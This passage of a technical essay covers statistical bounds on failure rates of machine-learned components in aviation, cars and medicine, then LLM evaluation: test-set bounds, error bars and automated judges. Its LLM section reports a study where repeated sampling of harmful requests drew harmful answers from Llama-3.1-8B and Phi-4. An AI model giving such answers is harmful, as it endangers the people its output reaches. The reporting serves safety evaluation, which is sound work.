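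These are research benchmarks, but deployed products can do badly too. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues examined a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations. When they applied it to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 76–83% in Epic's documents. Guessing would give 50%. At an alert level within the recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. A different definition of when sepsis begins probably accounts for part of the gap, so the patients may have differed less than the gap suggests. But a difference in definition between test and use is just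 as harmful, and a larger test set with the developer's labels would not have revealed it.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, explains why such drops are common. Training usually minimises the average error, which can mean less accuracy on rare cases in exchange for more on frequent ones. When the rare cases become frequent, the error rises. The committee mentions imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used in hospitals with more veterans or rural patients. Two other causes are gaps in the training data and differences between simulated and real inputs. According to slides on the MLEAP project published by EASA, developers often don't address whether their data are complete and representative, and tools for checking this are lacking.

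A drop from the table should not be used directly as Δ. The networks there had error rates of several per cent or more before the change, and an allowance of 11 points would rule out every network under a 5% limit. Scaling the error may be more realistic. If the runway network's 0.8% error rose by the same factor as in the tumour task, it would be 3.5%. However, the effect of a hospital's slide scanner on error is weak evidence of what would happen with helicopters.

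The developers can get more relevant evidence by withholding whole conditions from training. Suppose they have recordings from 20 airports. They train the network 20 times, leaving out a different airport each time, and measure the failure rate there. If these 20 airports and a future one could equally well have come in any order, the chance that the future one has the highest failure rate is at most 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The highest measured rate then gives an allowance with a statistical basis, at least for networks trained in this way. To make the same claim at δ = 0.0001, however, they would need 9,999 airports.

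### Adding the chance of leaving the intended scope

Kläs and colleagues put part of the allowance into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe, with the evidence for each step. Their stop-sign network is meant for German roads, and its 0.2% limit covers only signs that it misses without a warning. Let U be the upper limit from the test and p_oos the probability that an input is out of scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France or Germany has changed the design of its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there:

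p_op ≤ U · (1 − p_oos) + p_oos

They then subtract the failures that the system catches while driving. Let d be the share of in-scope failures that the system flags as doubtful, and c the share of out-of-scope inputs that it recognises. With a tiny correction to their algebra, the full formula is

p_op ≤ U · (1 − p_oos) · (1 − d) + p_oos · (1 − c)

Wrong labels enter through U, which rises by their share of the test data.

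In the worked case, experts use data on past vehicle locations and changes in road signs to estimate p_oos at 0.05%. In a sample of about 200 failures, the system flags 85, or 43%. The lower limit at 99.99% confidence is 30%, so d is 0.3. Half of the out-of-scope cases are cars abroad, and satellite positioning recognises 99% of those, which makes c 0.495. The table shows the highest U allowed as each piece of evidence is added.

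| Evidence in the calculation | Highest U, perfect labels | Highest U, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Chance of being out of scope | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Detection of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Location check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In the right-hand column, U is the limit calculated from the imperfect labels. In the second row, the network's permitted failures fall by a quarter, even though only one input in 2,000 is out of scope. Accounting for imperfect labels reduces them by even more. A location check that any navigation system can perform restores some of the permitted failures, and an assessor can see how much each claim changes the total.

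The first of the two formulas has the same form as Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's x + y − xy, with p_oos in place of the expert's doubt, so p_oos must be smaller than the target. The runway aid can meet this condition easily. With U at 1.26%, the 5% limit would hold even if 3.8% of the inputs were out of scope and the network failed on all of them. For a target of 0.00001, someone would have to show that fewer than one input in 100,000 is out of scope.

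Experts usually have to estimate p_oos, because statistics alone are rarely enough. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the confidence level, but it is hard to say what a 99.99% pessimistic estimate would be. They also let p_oos grow with time, as streets and signs change, so a safety argument that holds at launch can later stop holding. U and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the combined result holds with only 99.98% confidence unless the developers raise the confidence level of both.

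A more serious gap is that the formula doesn't cover a change in the mix of inputs within the scope. In the example with dusk and night, every input stays in scope, so p_oos is zero and the formula gives 1.26% although the true rate is 1.5%. Kläs and colleagues treat representative data as a separate claim and put numbers only on wrong labels. One can fill the gap by combining their formula with the density ratio:

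p_op ≤ Γ · U · (1 − p_oos) + p_oos

If no in-scope case becomes more than twice as common and 1% of inputs are out of scope, the runway limit is 3.5%. This adds a shift allowance of 2.2 points to the sampling margin. An assessor who disagrees can challenge the factor of two or the 1%, which is easier than challenging an unexplained allowance of 2.2 points.

### Monitors and their own errors

A system that recognises unfamiliar inputs can reduce the share of inputs on which the network operates without protection. EASA expects applicants to combine such monitoring with functions that keep the aircraft safe when an input falls outside the domain. EASA considers monitoring relatively simple for inputs with few dimensions and much harder for images, video or language.

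Dalla Corte describes an alternative to range checks like those in the runway aid, in which a second learned model, a *discriminator*, scores how typical each input is. The discriminator doesn't depend on experts having listed the right parameters, but it adds another component that can be wrong, and it needs training examples from outside the domain.

Suppose 1% of inputs are out of scope, and a monitor rejects 90% of them along with 5% of normal inputs. Of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 90 that are out of scope and 495 that are normal, so 85% of its rejections are false alarms. Out-of-scope inputs fall from 1% of all inputs to 0.1% of those it accepts. That may be worthwhile if switching off the guidance is harmless. But if the guidance switches off too often, pilots may stop trusting it or try to override the monitor.

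The 5% is easy to measure on ordinary flights, but the 90% is not. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for advanced monitors, because developers have representative examples only from inside the scope. They still recommend using these monitors, but leaving them out of the calculation. A detection rate can be justified for satellite positioning, because its accuracy at a border is known.

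The National Academies reach a similar conclusion. Developers can hold back some kinds of unusual input from training and check whether the monitor detects them, but this works only if the unusual inputs that arise after deployment resemble the ones held back, which nobody can test beforehand. The report adds that monitors can miss cases because a network learns to represent only the differences that mattered in training. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network's representation of it may look normal, and a monitor that relies on this representation will accept it.

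*SafeML*, by Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), looks at batches of inputs instead of single ones. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developers store how each input feature is distributed within each class.
2. In operation, the system collects unlabelled inputs and groups them by the class that the network assigned.
3. It compares the two distributions with a statistical distance. One of these, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.
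4. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is large, the system hands over to a person or another method.

Aslansefat and colleagues also convert the distance into an estimate of the classifier's accuracy. On an artificial dataset, the estimates for four classifiers that worked well were within nine percentage points of their lowest true accuracy across repeated tests. A fifth classifier could only separate the classes with a straight line, which doesn't work on this dataset. Its true accuracy was as low as 51%, but the estimates from five distances ranged from 76% to 99%. Overestimating accuracy is the worst kind of error for a safety monitor, because it can lead to approval of a classifier that is little better than guessing. The estimates were probably too high because the correct class depended on two features in combination, while each feature on its own looked much the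 same in both classes.

Working in batches also limits what such a monitor can detect. For a single feature and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a standard inequality sets the alarm threshold for 600 independent inputs at a shift of 5.5 percentage points in the cumulative curve. A new condition that affects 1% of inputs can't move the curve by more than one point. Lowering the threshold to one point would take about 18,400 inputs, and the helicopter would land before the monitor had collected them. SafeML is therefore better suited to finding a gradual change across a fleet than to protecting a particular landing approach.

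### Losses when the model moves to the aircraft

Converting the network for the onboard computer can also raise its failure rate. In a network with memory, small rounding errors can build up over the 60 steps of each window. The simplest solution is to run the held-out test on the converted network, using the flight hardware, so that the bound from the test needs no allowance for conversion.

If the developers have already tested the original network, they can compare the two versions on unlabelled inputs. The converted network's failure probability exceeds the original's by at most the probability that one succeeds where the other fails. If analysis shows that conversion never moves the runway network's prediction by more than 5 metres, the developers can count errors above 365 metres, instead of 370, as failures in the original test. The resulting bound also covers the converted network.

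Dalla Corte requires that performance after integration deteriorate no more than the generalisation step allowed for. Read literally, this uses the same margin twice. With the exact bound and 7,284 inputs, the pass mark for a 5% limit is a failure rate of 4.1%, which leaves a margin of 0.9 points for chance. Suppose the original network just passes and the converted one fails on 4.6% of the same inputs. The loss of half a point is within the margin, but the upper bound on the converted network's failure rate is about 5.6%, which exceeds the limit. The converted network should have to meet the 4.1% pass mark itself.

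### Checking the allowance in service

Δ rests partly on judgement, so two EASA objectives cover comparing it with what happens after approval. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data the aircraft must record, both to find trends that might reduce the safety margin and to check assumptions such as the ODD. Under SA-03, the applicant defines metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. EASA suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with in-service data. It gives no values for the thresholds and expects better techniques to emerge from experience.

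To design such a check, the applicant first has to decide which change it should detect. Suppose the runway network is acceptable at a failure rate of 2% and unacceptable at 5%. The check may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and must detect the bad rate 90% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of labelled inputs is

n = ((1.645 · √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.282 · √(0.05 × 0.95)) / (0.05 − 0.02))² ≈ 289

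where 1.645 and 1.282 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to 5% and 10% on a bell curve. An exact binomial calculation gives 306 inputs, with an alarm if 11 or more fail. They have to be independent, so it is safest to take one window from each of 306 approaches. A fleet that flies 100 approaches a day would have them in just over three days.

Smaller changes take longer to find. Detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.5%, as in the example with dusk and night, would take about 1,900 labelled inputs. Frequent checks also cause more false alarms. Even if nothing is wrong, a monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one alarm in a year. The applicant can use a stricter threshold, but then needs more data to detect the same change.

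The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety, because the check would miss a 5% failure rate one time in ten. But the same data can support a stronger claim. If only two of the 306 inputs fail, the exact bound at δ = 0.0001 is 4.5%. This bound applies directly to the failure rate in operation, without any Δ, provided that the 306 are a random sample of the approaches flown. It covers only the period in which the data were collected, and the failure rate may be different next winter.

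This suggests introducing a new system in stages. The network first runs on some flights without showing its output to the pilot, and engineers compare its predictions with what happened. Satellite navigation supplies the labels for this comparison within seconds, and the National Academies note that systems predicting how cars and pedestrians will move have the same advantage.

The labels become harder to interpret once the guidance is switched on. If the aid predicts a drift to the left and the pilot corrects it, the helicopter won't be where the network predicted, and the check would count a useful warning as a failure. If the operator keeps hiding the output on a small, randomly chosen share of approaches, it will have a cleaner comparison, but this still won't show how the network performs when pilots respond to it.

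### When operation supplies no labels

A camera on a car doesn't record whether the network overlooked a stop sign. Without labels or further assumptions, no amount of operational data can put an upper bound on p_op, because the same inputs are compatible with any set of correct answers. The cheapest solution is usually to label a random sample. For the check above, experts would have to label 306 images per evaluation period, which is affordable for most products. The sample has to be random because labelling only the images that a monitor flagged or a driver complained about would not show how often the network fails unnoticed.

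Unlabelled data can still show that the mix has changed. Suppose the share of night-time inputs with less than 1 km of visibility rises from 1.3% to 10%. Raising an alarm when three or more of 52 independent inputs belong to this group is enough to detect the change with the same error rates. Detecting the resulting rise in failures takes almost 40 times as many inputs, and they need labels. Once the change in the mix is detected, the operator can reweight the original test results to estimate the new failure rate, or restrict use until there is more test data for those conditions. This works only for the conditions that the developers listed.

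Comparing the network with a second system can reveal some of the failures that the test data missed. If a conventional algorithm fails on at most 1% of inputs and the network disagrees with it on 2%, the network fails on at most 3%, by the same argument as for surrogate models. The disagreement rate can be measured without labels, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. But the 3% bound holds only if the algorithm still fails on at most 1% of inputs under the new conditions, and fog that causes the network to fail may also cause the algorithm to fail.

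## How does a bound per input become a failure probability for the system?

All the bounds so far apply to a single input, but most probability targets in aviation are per flight hour. For example, the target for Major failures of the runway aid's hardware is 0.00001 per flight hour. At five outputs per second, the network processes 18,000 inputs an hour. If it failed on 1% of them, it would fail about 180 times an hour.

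Whether that is dangerous depends on how the failures are spread over time. One wrong prediction stays on the pilot's display for a fifth of a second, and a filter may remove it, but twenty seconds of wrong guidance could lead the helicopter away from the centreline. To convert the failure rate per input into a failure probability for the system, engineers have to decide which pattern of wrong predictions counts as a system failure, then estimate how often it occurs.

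### Three conversions

Dalla Corte sketches three conversions as possible future work. With p for the failure probability per input and N for the number of inputs per hour, the probability F of a system failure in one hour is

- F = 1 − (1 − p)^N if a single failure is enough
- F = (N/k) · p^k if it takes k failures in a row
- F = 1 − (1 − P)^N, or about N · P, if it takes at least m failures within a short window, where P is the binomial probability of that many failures in one window.

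If a single wrong output is enough to make the system fail, an error rate of 1% per input makes a system failure practically certain within the hour. To meet the target of 0.00001, the network could fail on at most one input in 1.8 billion. Showing this at δ = 0.0001 would take about 17 billion independent inputs without a failure.

If a system failure instead takes five failures in a row, or one second of wrong guidance, the formula gives 0.00000036 per hour, well within the target. This is an undercount, because dividing N by k splits the hour into 3,600 separate blocks and counts only the runs that fill a block exactly. A run can start at any input, and counting every possible start gives 0.0000018, nearly five times as much. The window formula also gives 0.0000018 for five failures in a window of five inputs, which is the same event as five in a row.

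Both figures are below the target, so the counting error would matter little if the inputs were independent. Dalla Corte calls independence a strong assumption, so he leaves the conversions out of his main requirements.

### Failures that last

Because neighbouring windows of flight data overlap, the runway network's failures tend to come in runs. A simple model describes this with one extra number, the probability that a failure persists to the next input. If this probability is 0.9 and the overall failure rate is still 1%, each of the 180 failures per hour has a 0.1 probability of being the last in its run, so there are about 18 runs an hour. A run reaches five inputs with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so about 12 runs an hour are long enough to count as a system failure.

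| Chance that a failure persists to the next input | Runs of five or more failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent inputs) | 0.0000018 |
| 10% | 0.016 |
| 50% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 12 |

The network fails on 1% of inputs in every row, so these cases can't be distinguished by counting failures alone. Even a persistence of 10% makes long runs of failures about 9,000 times as frequent as they would be if failures were independent.

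The sampling margin affects the number of long runs far less than persistence does. For the network with a measured failure rate of 0.8%, the exact binomial bound was 1.26%. Using the bound instead of the measured rate multiplies the number of long runs by about ten if the inputs are independent, and by 1.6 if the persistence is 90%. Raising the persistence from 1% to 90% multiplies that number by more than six million. Developers who want a figure per flight hour should therefore study how long failures last before they collect more data to reduce ε.

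They could also try to make the system tolerate longer runs of wrong guidance. With independent inputs, the system meets the target if it can tolerate any run shorter than one second. With a persistence of 0.9, it would have to tolerate any run shorter than 28 seconds, during which the helicopter flies about 2 km of its 10 km approach. This still assumes that every failure has the same chance of ending at each step, but failures caused by fog may last for the whole approach.

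The formulas describe an hour of continuous use, but the runway aid is used for only two or three minutes per approach. If a flight hour includes one approach with 600 inputs, the expected number of long runs falls from 12 to about 0.4 per flight hour, which is still 39,000 times the target.

Dalla Corte also adds a term for the loss of performance on new data, P_GAP, and requires F + P_GAP ≤ P_req, where P_req is the target per flight hour. He gives no formula for P_GAP. It can't be ε, because ε is a difference between failure rates per input, not per flight hour. The easiest solution is to use the upper limit p̂ + ε in place of p in the conversion. All three formulas increase with p, so the result is an upper limit with the same confidence, as long as the assumption about dependence is right.

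### From a safety objective to a single image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with a target for the system and deriving what the network has to achieve on one image.

His example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network looks for the signs that mark areas aircraft may not enter. When the software confirms a sign, it warns the crew. The derivation has five steps:

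1. The safety assessment classifies a missing or false warning as Minor, which allows a probability of 0.001 per flight hour.
2. A *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, shares this budget among the components. The sign detector gets 0.0004 per flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft is assumed to meet two signs per flight on average, which leaves 0.0002 per taxi operation.
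3. The detector has time to examine 12 images of a sign. It confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign seven times or more.
4. If the 12 results are independent, the probability of seven or more misses follows the binomial distribution. It stays within 0.0002 as long as the network misses the sign in at most 12.4% of images.
5. Pai sets the pass mark for the test at 10%, which leaves 2.4 percentage points for the generalisation gap. As a precaution he uses only half of this, so ε is 1.2 points. With δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 26,393 independent images.

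For a yes-or-no decision, the *generalisation error*, learning theory's term for the average error, equals the failure probability. The 12.4% therefore acts as p_req and the 10% as the pass mark. The voting rule is why these figures are so lenient. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would miss only one sign in 20,000, provided the misses are independent.

The choice of rule has a large effect. The network could miss the sign in 17.7% of images if the threshold were five detections instead of six, but in only 8.7% if it were seven. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely, but Pai leaves these for later work and admits that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic. He also assumes that the camera works and that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign.

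Hoeffding's inequality requires more images than necessary, as Pai notes. With the Chernoff bound, about 2,500 independent images would be enough to show that a network with a measured miss rate of 10% has a true miss rate below 12.4%. However, his δ of 0.001 is too large for the target. It is five times the permitted probability of missing a sign, and by the p_req + δ argument the worst-case probability is 0.0012.

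Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. He says he assumes independence only to define the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, correlated data. But the 12.4% limit itself depends on that assumption. Suppose a network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the other signs in every image. Its miss rate per image is 10%, so it passes the per-image test, but it misses 500 times as many signs as the target allows.

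One of Pai's requirements, that the system miss fewer than 0.0002 signs per taxi operation, would rule out this network. To verify it directly at δ = 0.001, the developers would need about 34,500 independent encounters with a sign, all successful, which is more than 400,000 images at 12 per encounter. The per-image limit is useful as a design goal and for rejecting bad networks early, but meeting it doesn't show that the system meets its target.

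### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Pai's calculation gives every image the same chance of a miss, although a sign in fog is harder to find than one in sunshine. Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many small cells and weight each cell by how often it occurs in operation:

p_op = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m

Op is the probability that the next input falls into a given cell, and λ is the network's failure probability within that cell. Software engineers call the full set of Op values the *operational profile*. The formula is the same weighted average as for the six groups of light and visibility, but with thousands of cells.

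To estimate it, Dong and colleagues

1. choose cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer
2. estimate the operational profile from recorded data, by placing a small bell curve on each recorded input and adding up the curves
3. feed the network random inputs from each cell and count its failures
4. multiply and add, keeping track of the uncertainty in both estimates.

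They first tried this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. They then repeated the exercise on two artificial datasets, one with few points and one with many.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
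| Few points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Many points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, the weights raise the estimate by more than half compared with an unweighted average, because the model fails mostly near the boundary between the classes and many operational inputs lie there.

All three weighted estimates are lower than the test error, one of them by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But they also assume that their data come from the operational profile, in which case the test error estimates the same probability and should not be so much higher. Part of the difference probably comes from cells without data, where the method takes the model's own majority answer as correct. A cell in which the model is always wrong then counts as free of failures, which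 makes the model look safer than it is.

The published upper limit for the Siemens example also looks too low. At 97.5% confidence it is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The formula in the paper adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published figure matches adding 1.96 times the variance, which the paper gives as 0.000004. If 0.000004 is the variance, the limit should be about 0.88%.

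Images have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers to estimate the operational profile, and test only a sample of cells. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, which uses deliberately disturbed images. Adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability. This is possible because the method spreads its test inputs evenly around each photograph, as if every kind of pixel noise were equally likely. A real camera doesn't produce such noise, so the estimate measures resistance to disturbances as well as reliability in use.

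The main case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. Dong and colleagues trace how a wrongly identified object could cause erratic navigation and bring the robot too close to the equipment, and put these events into a fault tree. They could work backwards from a tolerable probability for the final event to the network's permitted failure rate, but they have no such probability. They suggest using the performance of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but note that the statistics may not exist. They also tested the method on a real ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic signs.

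An operational profile gives a better value of p_op when some inputs are harder than others, but it doesn't describe the order in which inputs arrive. Dong and colleagues define their measure for independent inputs, but a robot that films the same pipe for a minute receives long series of inputs from neighbouring cells. The rate per input therefore still has to be converted into a rate per mission.

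### What testing alone can show

Developers can avoid the conversion by testing the whole system and counting hours instead of inputs. Dependence between inputs within an hour then does not matter, provided that the hours are independent of each other. For a target of 0.00001 failures per flight hour, the zero-failure rule requires about 921,000 hours without a failure at δ = 0.0001. A hundred helicopters that each fly 500 hours a year would take about 18 years to reach that total.

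For catastrophic failures of large aircraft, the usual target is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing would require 9.2 billion hours without a failure, or more than a million years of continuous flight. Even at 50% confidence, the test would take 79,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) use these numbers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of ordinary software on which lives depend. Standard methods require an impractical amount of testing. *Reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, don't reduce that amount enough.

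Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites them on the limits of what can be claimed for software that must be extremely dependable. Under Bayesian reasoning with a flat prior, software that has run for n hours without failure has only about a half chance of surviving the next n. To be 99.9% sure that it will survive the next n hours, one needs about 1,000 times as many successful hours. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability one can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

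According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest safety level, but elsewhere recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

For conventional software, engineers can rely on a rigorous development process instead of estimating a failure probability. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that this is not enough for a learned model. They think a learned model contributes to random failures much as hardware does, so its failures should count towards the system's limit on random failures.

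Braband and Schäbe considered whether a record of safe operation could show that the model stays within its share. They say this would take 3 million failure-free hours for the lowest safety level of IEC 61508 and 300 million for the highest, and that such records are hard to accumulate in practice. At 95% confidence, 300 million hours support a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, but at δ = 0.0001 they support only one in 33 million. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

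In Braband and Schäbe's example, a classifier decides between "left" and "right" from a single number, which follows a bell curve for each class. If the threshold lies five standard deviations from both averages, the error probability is 0.0000003, which can be calculated without millions of tests. But the result depends on the far ends of the curves. If one input in a thousand comes from a curve twice as wide, the error probability is more than 20 times as high, and a sample of a few thousand inputs would hardly reveal the difference. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the true model is known.

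For neural networks, they ask for either a perfect score on the training data or a well-calculated error probability. A perfect score is not enough, since networks can also learn random labels perfectly. Calculating the error probability again depends on the bounds and their sample sizes. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report for American regulators, lists the kinds of evidence that a safety case for a learned component needs, but leaves open how much would be sufficient at each level of criticality.

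### Can redundancy close the gap?

The usual reply is that no one needs to trust a single network. Engineers have long built very reliable systems by combining less reliable parts so that one can fail without harm.

Dalla Corte gives a formula for a majority vote. If three networks each fail on 1% of inputs, and they fail independently, at least two of them fail together on

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.03%

of inputs. With five networks, three or more fail together on about 0.001%. He warns that the formula may be too optimistic if the networks' errors are highly correlated.

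Even a small correlation between failures makes the vote much less reliable. If a tenth of each network's failures are shared by all three, the vote fails on about 0.12% of inputs, four times as many as with independent failures. Adding more networks can't bring this below 0.1%, because they all vote for the wrong answer on the shared failures.

Real networks share much more than a tenth of their errors. The similarity that Mania and colleagues measured between two typical ImageNet models implies that, if both are equally accurate, the other is wrong about 70% of the time when one is wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be 26%. The proportion may differ for networks that rarely fail, but it is likely to stay high. Networks for the same task, even when trained from different random starting weights, usually learn from the same data, with the same gaps and wrong labels, and receive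 their inputs from the same sensors.

Developers can try to make the networks more different, for instance with separate datasets or another type of sensor, but it is hard to show that this has worked. Suppose two channels must fail together at most once in a billion hours. If they are independent, each can be allowed to fail once in about 32,000 hours, which the developers could show with 291,000 failure-free hours per channel. If one in a hundred of a channel's failures coincides with a failure of the other, they fail together more than 300 times as often as allowed. Testing each channel separately wouldn't reveal this, and testing the pair together would take the 9.2 billion hours that redundancy was meant to avoid.

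Butler and Finelli raise this objection to software written in several versions by separate teams. In a shorter account, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to support taking it as an axiom.

Monitors and pilots may also fail on the same inputs as the network, although they differ from it more than a second network would. With one approach per flight hour and a persistence of 0.9, the runway network produces about 0.4 long runs of failures per hour. To meet the target of 0.00001 per hour, the other layers have to stop all but one in 39,000 of these runs. Three layers that each stop 99% would be more than enough if they failed independently, since only one run in a million would get past all three. But the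 same fog may cause the network to fail, keep the monitor from detecting the failure and prevent the pilot from seeing the runway. If the first layer still stops 99% but each later layer misses 20% of what got past the one before it, one run in 2,500 gets through, and the system misses its target by a factor of 16.

Testing a single layer is feasible because 917 failures, all caught, are enough to show a detection rate of 99% at δ = 0.0001. Testing all three layers together would take about 363,000 failures, all caught. A simulator could produce that many, but they would have to resemble the failures that occur in flight.

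One argument for redundancy does not assume that the layers fail independently. If a system fails only when all its layers fail, it cannot fail more often than its most reliable layer. A single layer that engineers can verify by conventional means is therefore worth more than several learned layers whose errors may coincide.

The runway aid could have such a layer. A simple program can calculate where the helicopter would be in ten seconds if it kept its present speed and direction. As long as its acceleration stays below 3.7 m/s², more than a third of gravitational acceleration, it will end up within 185 metres of that point. If the program also rejects every prediction more than 185 metres from the point, no prediction that the pilot sees can be wrong by more than 370 metres, the threshold for a failure. This guarantee holds for any network and has no δ. It depends on the sensors, the program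 and the helicopter's acceleration, all of which engineers can assess without machine learning. The network's failure rate would then determine how often the guidance disappears from the display, rather than how often it is dangerously wrong.

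## Does the method carry over to large language models?

A test-set bound contains no term for the size of the model, so it holds for a language model with a trillion weights just as it does for the runway network with 43,458. (Training-data bounds for language models also exist, but they limit errors in predicting text, not harmful answers.) As before, the developers must freeze the model before the test, including its standing instructions and sampling settings. They must also draw prompts independently from a fixed distribution and have a reliable way to judge whether an answer is a failure.

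### No harmful answer in 10,000 prompts

Suppose the developers draw 10,000 independent prompts, let the model answer each one once, and find no harmful answers. By the zero-failure rule, the failure probability is at most 0.092% at δ = 0.0001. Over a billion uses, that allows up to 921,000 harmful answers on average. At 95% confidence, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300,000 harmful answers. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses at δ = 0.0001, the developers would need 9.2 billion prompts without a failure.

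People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), so a billion uses is not many.

Language models also differ from the runway network in that they normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The failure probability p averages over the prompts and this randomness. To measure how much a single answer can miss, Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0%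 to 27%.

These results are compatible with a low p, because a request that causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts adds very little to the average. They matter when somebody can repeat the request, because with a failure probability of 0.0001 per answer, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Error bars for evaluations

Developers often report a model's benchmark score without any margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical population, an assumption that generalisation bounds also require.

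Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or the same problem in ten languages. Using Anthropic's models, Miller compared standard errors that ignore these groups with ones that account for them. The last column converts his figures into effective sample sizes.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, groups ignored | Standard error, groups included | Equivalent independent questions |
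|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,800 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about the score. Asking the model each question several times reduces only the error that comes from randomness in its answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and further answers can't bring the total reduction above two-thirds.

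*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether the design-effect formula predicts such losses in advance. On school mathematics problems generated from templates, the score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the formula implies that these 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The effect was smaller for programming tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

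Qiu also found that the results of a concentrated test can't show how unreliable the test is. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, intervals based on the test's own estimate of variation between projects never contained the true score. Estimating the correlation from earlier results restored coverage to 94–95% on the concentrated programming tests. On the mathematics problems, however, the simple formula underestimated the increase in spread by 13–21% because it didn't account for the problems being drawn from a limited pool.

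Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, the same defect Langford found for decision trees.

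Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, a corrected bell-curve formula, and consider the exact binomial interval wider than necessary. That objection doesn't hold when failures are rare. With no failures in 100 prompts and δ = 0.0001, the exact bound, which is guaranteed, gives an upper limit of 8.8%, while Wilson's formula gives 12%.

### Automated judges

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers often use a second language model to grade them. If the judge misses some failures, the bound limits the rate of *detected* failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* gives a standard correction, which for failures reads

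p = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where r is the share of answers that the judge flags, q₁ is the share of real failures that it catches and q₀ is the share of acceptable answers that it passes.

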